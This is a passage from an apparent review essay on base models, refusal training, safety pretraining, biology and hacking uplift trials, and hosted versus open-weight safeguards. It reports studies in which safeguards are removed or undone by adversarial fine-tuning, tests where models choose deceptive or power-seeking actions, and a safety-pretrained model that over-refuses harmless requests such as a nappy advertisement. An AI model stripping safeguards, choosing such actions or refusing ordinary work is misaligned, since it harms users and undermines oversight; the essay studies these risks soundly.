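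One commenter suggested that filtering removes examples of people complying with harmful requests and so leaves refusal as the more likely response, but withdrew the suggestion after considering the LLaMA 1 results. Later experiments also count against it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text. Using only the text with the best safety rating raised the rate of harmful responses from 38.8% to 43.8%. The team thought that a model never exposed to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, they measured both rates after post-training and some further training on mathematics, so the figures are only indirect evidence about base models.

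*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested base models directly, comparing one trained only on safe text with three also trained on refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which suggests that removing harmful text is a poor way to teach refusal. The study had no model trained on ordinary, unfiltered web text, so it does not show whether filtering is better or worse than leaving the harmful text in.

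Instruction data is a more convincing explanation for Qwen. The Qwen2 report says that Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data, as in "previous Qwen models", which implies that Qwen 1.5's did too. The Qwen 1.5 base model also handled the exact message format of its chat version, whereas Gemma 2's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its chat version's format. If Qwen's instruction data included refusals, the model had already received a little safety training during pretraining.

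Training on ordinary writing therefore seems to be enough to produce some refusals, and transcripts or instruction data probably make them more fluent. The 2024 test cannot show how much each contributes, because no two of its models differed in only one respect.

### What recent developers put into base models

It has since become normal to train base models, including Olmo 3, on instruction data. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a "cooldown" that uses some data from the latest midtraining phase. Three-quarters of the cooldown's roughly 3.5 billion tokens come from small, mostly curated or synthetic datasets, including instructions in chat format, English questions with answers, and multiple-choice questions with written explanations.

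Arcee AI wrote in *Trinity Large*, an early 2026 announcement, that most models released as "base" have some instruction data "baked in". The company published two pretrained versions of its roughly 400-billion-parameter model. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on all 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy saved after the first 10 trillion, before the company added any instruction data or began lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

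In its model cards, Arcee AI says that the early version, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, has no "pre-baked alignment" and that the later version, *Trinity-Large-Base*, also dates from before any instruction tuning. Both descriptions can be accurate, because "instruction tuning" usually means a separate post-training stage, not instruction data mixed into earlier stages. But a reader who saw only the later version's card could easily assume that the model had never been trained on such data.

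Even TrueBase was trained on more than untouched web text. Arcee's data partner generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full training run, mostly by rephrasing existing material. Only 7 trillion tokens of training remained after TrueBase was saved, so if Arcee used all the synthetic text, more than a trillion tokens of it went into TrueBase. Recent web text may also contain chatbot conversations. Comparing refusals from the two Trinity versions would still be informative because they come from the same training run, but it would not separate the effect of instruction data from that of 7 trillion tokens of further training.

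A recent base model may already have some of the behaviour that post-training is supposed to add. In a misuse study, comparing it with its chat version would then underestimate the total contribution of refusal training, because some of that training came before the developer saved the base model.

### Stories about AI and the alignment prior

A base model's predictions about an AI assistant cover more than whether it refuses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI affects the rest of the alignment prior, the mix of good and bad conduct that the model predicts for a persona. In their tests, aligned behaviour includes honesty with developers and accepting shutdown, while misaligned behaviour includes deception and seeking power.

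The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first was trained on the unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents that matched a list of terms about AI or sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other text from the same collection. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving badly.

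The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic stories covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, based on textbooks, tested whether any effect extended to situations that the stories had not been written to cover.

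| Training text | Misaligned choice, questions with matching stories | Misaligned choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question has only two answers, so a model that guesses will choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and the 45% score is close to that. Suppose a model reliably chooses the aligned action on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its misaligned rate is then (1 − k)/2, so rates of 45%, 31% and 9% correspond to k values of 10%, 38% and 82%. Real models need not work this way, but the calculation shows that the unfiltered model had a slight preference for the aligned action, not a marked preference for the misaligned one.

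The stories of badly behaved AI only moved the score from 45% to 51%, which is still close to guessing, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, on both sets of questions. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions.

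None of these questions is a request for help with a crime. A model could accept shutdown and tell its developers the truth, yet still give a user dangerous instructions, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a base model would comply with harmful requests. They show that a modest amount of text can change what a base model predicts about an assistant, which is the mechanism the persona selection model relies on.

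All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with stories of good behaviour 9% of the time. Much of the difference between the base models remained. The safety examples in this post-training mainly concerned misuse and toxic text, so the large remaining gap on questions about deception and power is unsurprising and is not evidence that post-training does little to prevent misuse.

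After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. Maini and colleagues' results with filtered text are consistent with this.

The stories also worked when added late. Post-trained models had a misaligned rate of 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout pretraining and midtraining, and 15.2% when about 500 million tokens of them appeared only in a short extra stage at the end. That amount is less than a fifth of the curated text in the Jais 3 cooldown. A developer could therefore change a base model's alignment prior considerably by adding a small amount of text near the end of training, and outsiders might not know unless the developer published the data.

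### Refusals taught during pretraining

Maini and colleagues tried to make base models safer before any post-training. They rated web text for harmfulness and rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the risks. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into articles about why the harmful behaviour is wrong. They also placed warning tags in harmful passages so the model would learn to recognise harmful text.

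The test of the base models used harmful requests rewritten as the beginnings of texts for the model to continue. This suits a base model better than a bare question because it doesn't depend on the model answering. The safety-pretrained model's harmfulness rate was 11%, compared with 44% for a standard base model of the same size. The test doesn't show whether the harmful completions would have worked as instructions.

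After safety post-training, both models had harmfulness rates close to zero on direct requests. The benefit of the safety work in pretraining reappeared only when the team trained the models further on school mathematics, which weakened the standard model's refusals and raised its rate to 38.8%. Adding the rewritten passages to pretraining lowered this to 33.6%, adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral articles lowered it to 20.0%. The complete method, which included warning tags, lowered it to 8.4%. Teaching refusals in pretraining thus added little to post-training on direct requests, but made the protection more durable.

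Sam and colleagues also varied when they introduced the new material during a training run of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the material was introduced after 20% or 60% of the run. Introducing it at the start worked best with a special sampling method that steers away from passages likely to carry a warning tag. However, a person who runs an open-weight model can choose ordinary sampling instead.

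In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues tried a different approach called safety reflection. They divided the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier add a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. They cut the text off after an unsafe verdict, so the model learned to judge what it had just written and stop if it was harmful. On completion prompts from Maini and colleagues' study, a standard base model with 1.7 billion parameters had a harmfulness rate of 9.89%. Safety reflection lowered this to 2.92%, and also adding short hints that connected each segment to the next lowered it to 1.01%.

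The two standard base models had the same size and basic design, but one scored 44% and the other 9.89% on apparently the same prompts. Maini and colleagues had trained theirs on six times as much text and on a wider mix of sources. The judges' standards may also have differed. The reductions within each study are therefore more informative than a comparison between the studies, and neither starting figure is a typical rate for base models.

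Li and colleagues also argue that safe training text is not enough. In an invented world of drugs and their effects, they removed all statements that answered which drug would cause a given harm. The models could still sometimes produce the answer by reversing statements about side effects. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated this, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from about 73% to 54%. These were very small models in an artificial setting, but the problem is real for dangerous subjects, where harmful instructions often depend on facts that doctors or engineers need.

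Teaching refusal early can also make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues reported little loss of helpfulness, but Li and colleagues found that the finished version of the safety-pretrained model refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style. It also refused to write a nappy advertisement, saying it could not help promote products, especially for children. It scored about 13% on a standard test of following instructions, compared with 27% for Li and colleagues' ordinary model. The models also differ in other training, so safety pretraining may not be the only cause.

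Safety reflection also depended on later training. When Li and colleagues used it only in pretraining and followed it with ordinary post-training, the finished model complied with harmful requests under one attack about as often as a model trained without reflection (65% and 64%). Using it in both stages lowered the rate to 7%. In Tice and colleagues' study, by contrast, the effect of the stories persisted through ordinary post-training. One possible reason is that the stories changed which action the model preferred, whereas reflection taught the model to write verdicts in a format that ordinary post-training did not include.

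The researchers designed safety reflection for hosted models, where the developer controls both further training and how the model generates text. Without those controls, adversarial training raised the model's harmfulness rate from 7% to 79.5%. Refusals learned in pretraining can make an open-weight base model safer for people who use it as released, but in this experiment they gave little protection against adversarial retraining.

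## What people achieved with unrestricted models, 2023–2026

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help, usually by comparing people who have a language model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The best-known trials on dangerous technical tasks concern biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and that the necessary equipment and materials have become easier to get.

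### Why developers test helpful-only models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, compares two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was close to a helpful-only model. OpenAI used it to show the risks of GPT-4 with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch was the safety-trained version, which OpenAI had trained to be more helpful and also harmless.

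More than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to cybersecurity, helped OpenAI look for dangerous behaviour. According to a footnote, the comparison leaves out the base model because the expert testers had found it hard to use effectively. The footnote is a single sentence with no figures, but it is a rare first-hand report of how specialists coped with one of the most capable base models of its time. The experts knew their own subjects but may have had little practice prompting base models, so a more experienced user might have done better.

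GPT-4-early gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than the launch version. OpenAI found that the early model increased risk in areas such as planning attacks and finding sellers of illegal goods. The published examples were hand-picked, so they show what kinds of help the model could give but not how often it did so.

Developers also use helpful-only models to estimate the most a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. A base model is less suitable for this because it may change the subject instead of answering. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it ran automated tests on several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. In September 2026, it again used a helpful-only variant, this time to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign.

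### The first planning trials

The earliest trials asked people to write a plan for an attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one run for the research organisation RAND. The 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Some had the public version of one of two language models, and participants reported that refusals got in their way. Those with one model scored slightly lower than people who had only the internet, and those with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans had major flaws with or without AI.

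Because the models sometimes refused, it's unclear how much of this result was due to refusals and how much to a lack of ability. To address this, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) used a research-only version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. The trial included 50 participants with PhD-level expertise in biology and 50 students.

Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, and raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experts' larger gains may be due to chance. Both trials tested models that are now very old, and their results are mainly useful as a baseline.

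### Anthropic's trials with safeguards removed

In 2025 Anthropic reported several trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. In March 2025 the company reported that novices did somewhat better with the model, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

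The effect was larger with the later Claude 4 models. People with access to them, especially to Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic attributes the difference from the RAND result to improvements in the models. That is probably part of the explanation, but the RAND participants also had to deal with refusals.

The April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview included a harder trial. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own, using software tools.

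| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic says that the Mythos Preview groups had a helpful-only version, but does not say which version the groups with older models had. A group of six people with only internet access did significantly worse than the people with Mythos Preview, earning about 37% of the available points compared with 64%.

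The group using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group using the older Opus 4.5, but this does not necessarily mean the newer model was less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Each group also had only ten people, so a few weak protocols could change the average considerably.

No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. A simple calculation shows how far an average of 4.3 is from success. Suppose that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. The chance of avoiding all of them is then

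(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8 critical failures per protocol. On the same assumptions, an average of 1.8 gives a 15% chance of a protocol with no critical failures. These figures are rough because real errors tend to occur together, but they show that this chance can rise quickly as the average falls. Someone with such a protocol would still have to carry out the procedure in a laboratory, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

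In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological attack. All of them had the model, so the trial could not measure uplift against an internet-only group. Instead, outside experts judged how much the model had contributed and whether each plan would work. They rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem.

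Specialists in virology or weapons defence got further. Most of them developed a plan with the model that they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still required considerable outside expertise. They typically thought the model saved an expert meaningful time, but only two of the biology experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. Several thought it helped most in areas where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise partly because people don't notice errors outside their own field.

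Anthropic judged its later models similarly. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known weapons, but not the higher one. It found only modest differences in biology between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

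### Novices in a real laboratory

Laboratory work requires practical skill that written plans leave out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic, harmless protocols. Some had "a version of Claude" and the rest had only the internet. The pilot found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. This suggested that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had thought, although the pilot was too small and its protocols too simple to be conclusive.

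*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use ordinary online resources, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

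The models ran without safety classifiers, but they were probably still safety-trained and so could still refuse requests. That would make them less restricted than the public versions but not helpful-only. Refusals may have mattered little, because the researchers chose harmless materials for every task.

Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them objectives and safety training but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. There were five tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

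Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time. The trial found no evidence that AI raised the completion rate. But with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out either a large reduction or more than a doubling.

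The results for smaller steps look better for AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance across all participants (P = 0.059), but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks.

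People with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed in the cell task.

### Novices answering biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect on work done entirely at a computer. They tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

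Participants with AI could switch among several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. These were the public versions, with refusal training and deployment safeguards, so the trial shows what people could achieve despite those restrictions.

The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This number is an odds ratio. If p₁ is the accuracy with AI and p₀ the accuracy without it, the odds ratio is

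[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, though more than four in five of their answers were still wrong. From a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27%.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on three of these tests. The comparison does not show that AI gave novices an expert's understanding.

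The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some participants apparently rejected correct answers or did not know what to ask. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where people with AI beat every model, but a few participants had found some of its questions posted online in full.

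Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. A language model labelled the notes that mentioned trouble with refusals or filters. People who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty, and so would people whose questions never triggered one, so the figure doesn't show how many people tried to get past a refusal and succeeded. The percentages also fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

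The accuracy scores are better evidence about the safeguards. Novices scored much higher when they used public models, so the safeguards did not prevent uplift on these questions. Zhang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that current safety methods hardly reduce dangerous use in biology. Many of the questions are ones a biology student might reasonably ask, and a model that answers them may still refuse a request with an obviously harmful purpose. When the researchers tested four models alone on their longest virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts.

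### Why the laboratory result was weaker

AI probably helped less in the laboratory trial because the tasks were different. Weaker models or stronger safeguards can't explain the difference, since both trials used models from the same period and the laboratory trial had fewer restrictions.

A model can supply most of what someone needs to answer a question, but it can't handle equipment or easily show what healthy cells look like. This may be why participants in the laboratory valued videos so highly. The models were also unreliable on some written parts of the work, and in the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. A novice could discover such a mistake only after days of failed work. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

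The laboratory measure also required success on all three core tasks. Suppose the tasks are independent and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is then 0.4³, or 6.4%, which is close to the rate in the internet group. If AI raised each chance to 50%, the overall rate would be 12.5%. That would nearly double the number of people who finish, but most would still fail.

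Differences in starting rates also matter. In the cell task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their rate would have been only about 1.8 times as high. People without AI answered about 5% of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly, which left far more room for improvement.

Another possible explanation is that much of the uplift Zhang and colleagues measured came from AI finding and explaining information that was already public. The only set of problems on which they found no benefit was the long virology task, for which they gave both groups the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI apparently added little once people had the right document. This result is uncertain because only 15 people did the task and the instructions accidentally left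 out a section.

### Disagreements about the evidence

Small samples are a serious problem for almost all of these trials. The internet-only group in Anthropic's protocol trial had six people. Even the laboratory trial was too small, given how few participants finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, at the completion rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, an increase from 6.6% to about 12.4%. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting that increase would require roughly 300 people in each group.

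The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory, but stronger evidence against a very large effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rate with AI was 5.2%. The results for individual steps also suggest that any benefit in 2025 was modest.

The models in both 2026 papers are also out of date, as they come from mid-2025 and several generations have followed. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and specialised biology tools make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. Participants in the protocol trial with Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than those with older models, which supports this concern. However, the mid-2025 models already outperformed experts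 on some biology tests and still did not produce a large effect in the laboratory, so higher test scores since then are not enough to show that novices can now do the laboratory work.

One criticism of planning trials is that a good score on paper may not lead to success in practice. Anthropic accepts that such trials are "imperfect proxies" because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence, but it argues that they show it is plausible for AI to help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also co-sponsored a larger laboratory study to test this directly. That study was apparently Hong and colleagues' trial, which had the same funders. The trial found no clear effect, which strengthens the criticism for novices, at least for models of that period.

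The laboratory trial is an imperfect measure, and its errors could go in either direction. Participants received a working laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or join the tasks into one project, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But they could use the models only during sessions, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined person might continue for much longer. They were also novices, who may be worse than trained biologists at noticing a model's mistakes and asking good follow-up questions. No published trial appears to have measured uplift for trained biologists working in a laboratory.

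### No trial with a base model

No published trial appears to have given people a base model and measured how much it helped them with a dangerous technical task, so any estimate of that help has to be inferred. The GPT-3 propaganda experiment came closest, but it tested how finished articles affected readers.

Several findings suggest that an unmodified base model would help a novice less than a helpful-only version of the same model. Novices got less from finished assistants than the assistants could produce alone, even though the assistants answered questions directly and could explain their answers. A base model's user must also write a prompt that makes a useful answer likely and recognise a good completion among poor ones. OpenAI's experts found GPT-4's base model hard to use, and novices would probably find it harder still. The size of the difference is unknown and could be much smaller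 for someone experienced with base models.

The trials of helpful-only models are a better guide to what someone could do after training a base model further. The experiments with Llama 2 showed that training on about 1,000 good answers can greatly improve a base model's ability to follow instructions. But such a model may still be much less useful than the developer's own helpful-only model. Post-training now also builds reasoning ability, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search and research tools in its trials. The results may therefore overstate what an outsider could achieve with a base model of similar size and a small amount of extra training.

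A direct test would randomly assign people to use the internet alone, a base model, a helpful-only version of that model, or a safety-trained version, and give everyone the same harmless task. Comparing the groups would separate the effects of instruction training and refusal training on what people can do. Developers already have these versions of their models. A trial based on written questions would need far fewer people than a laboratory trial, because effects in written trials have been large enough to detect with 57 participants.

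## What post-training protects in hosted and downloadable models, 2025–2026

Who runs a model largely determines whether someone can get the kind of help measured in the uplift trials. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can inspect every request and reply. An open-weight model can run on any machine with enough memory, where the developer can't see how it is used.

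### Layers around a hosted model

Users of a hosted model normally can't reach the base model, although OpenAI sold access to the base model GPT-3. Their requests go to the finished assistant, so refusal training applies, and the developer can add other protections. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes three defences that AI companies combine: refusal training, classifiers that detect and reject dangerous queries, and vetting that controls which users can reach which models.

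A model trained to refuse can take the whole conversation into account and turn down one part of a request while helping with the rest. A classifier, a separate program that checks the text going in or coming out, can block a dangerous answer even when the model doesn't refuse. Developers can also vet users, so that a virologist can get answers that someone who hasn't been vetted can't. They can monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal, and ban the people responsible.

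These layers work best when they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training fails on 50 of every 1,000 harmful requests. If a classifier misses a tenth of those, 5 get through. But wording that gets past refusal training may well get past the classifier too. If the classifier misses half of the 50, 25 get through.

As a precaution, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that the company "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By 2026 the safeguards around the model mattered even more, because they are the only difference between the public Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users.

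*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, measures how often such protections lead to a refusal. Its test has 542 prompts written by 15 experts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public, and answer the other 144, which are harmless but sometimes close to a dangerous subject. Across 52 models, refusal rates for the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, with the highest rates in a few very capable hosted models. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and even the most cautious model answered 75%.

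Over three months, refusals of the dangerous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had added an outer layer of refusals in its API, and the model still answered the harmless prompts as often as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse fewer dangerous prompts. A hosted model's protection can therefore strengthen or weaken without a change in the model's name. BioTIER measures refusals of direct requests, and SecureBio has not yet added tests of how well the protections withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them.

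### Hacking tests without the safeguards

The abilities these layers restrict grew quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It was the hardest network the institute had built, with fairly strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

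The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show what the safeguards need to block, but not how well they block it. A real attack would probably be harder because, as Thesis9 points out, the test network had no security team watching it and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Safeguards that work equally well on two models leave more risk with the more capable one, because each failure is more serious. Suppose the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model for hacking. Against a network like Zero Energy, the remaining attempt would probably fail with GPT-5.6 Sol but succeed with GPT-6.2 Astra.

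Refusal training may also do less against hacking than against biological misuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that OpenAI's hosted model o3 refused only 0.7% of their hacking tasks, and that the company's open-weight model gpt-oss refused none. These tasks were mostly competition puzzles, so there was little reason to refuse them. It is also hard to decide which requests to refuse in real security work, because the steps for testing a network can look the same whether or not its owner has agreed to the test. Vetting users can help establish whether the owner has agreed.

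### Open-weight models

A person who downloads a model gets its refusal training but none of the safeguards that a hosting company adds around the model. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with a model's parameters can undo its safety training cheaply and with little loss of ability. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore mainly affect people who use it as released.

Some open-weight models offer little resistance even then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws or attack networks, but its weaker abilities limited the damage it could do. On an easier simulated network than Zero Energy, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared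 with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test with 41 flaws in a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so about 20 times on average.

A refusal test can fail to distinguish a model that is unable to give harmful answers from one that is unwilling. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore studied what a skilled, well-funded attacker might get the model to do. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version OpenAI used to represent this worst case scored above the level the company had set for human experts. This suggests that the released model already had the ability, or was close to having it, despite its score of zero.

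Even so, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the worst-case versions did not greatly extend what attackers could already do. In biology, the model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, its gains were within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

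OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for instance by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group found the worst-case versions below this level in biology and hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

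The comparison with other open-weight models, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because OpenAI had not looked for the worst-case versions of its competitors' models. The estimate of absolute risk is less certain, since a more inventive attacker might get further than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a long series of releases could take open-weight models past a dangerous level even if each added very little to the one before it. Their result applies to the models of mid-2025. A year later, Kimi K3 completed the easier simulated network in one of ten attempts.

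### Releasing the base model as well

If attackers can modify a chat model anyway, publishing its base model may add little risk. Let C be the most harm that an attacker could do starting from the chat model, and B the most they could do starting from the base model. Publishing both lets the attacker choose, so the base model adds

max(B, C) − C,

which is zero unless B is greater than C.

For a capable attacker, C is probably larger, because the chat model already has the abilities its developer added in post-training. Someone who starts from the base model has to repeat some form of that work or do without those abilities.

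The answer is different for someone who will only download a model and ask it a question. Llama 2's base model, unlike its chat version, gave harmful answers to most direct requests. For this person B is larger than C, and publishing the base model removes an obstacle. But people have already published modified versions of many open-weight chat models, and those versions are easier to use than a base model, so the extra risk from publishing the base model should be small for a popular model and somewhat larger for one that nobody has modified yet.

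The argument would also fail if developers found a way to make safety training permanent. Attackers could then do little with the chat model, but the base model would give them the same knowledge without the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind rarely survive more than a few hundred steps of adversarial training, so withholding the base model today adds very little protection.

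A small difference between B and C makes the decision about the chat model more important, but it doesn't make either release safe, since both could be high. Releasing both versions also has benefits to weigh, because researchers need them to study the effects of post-training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

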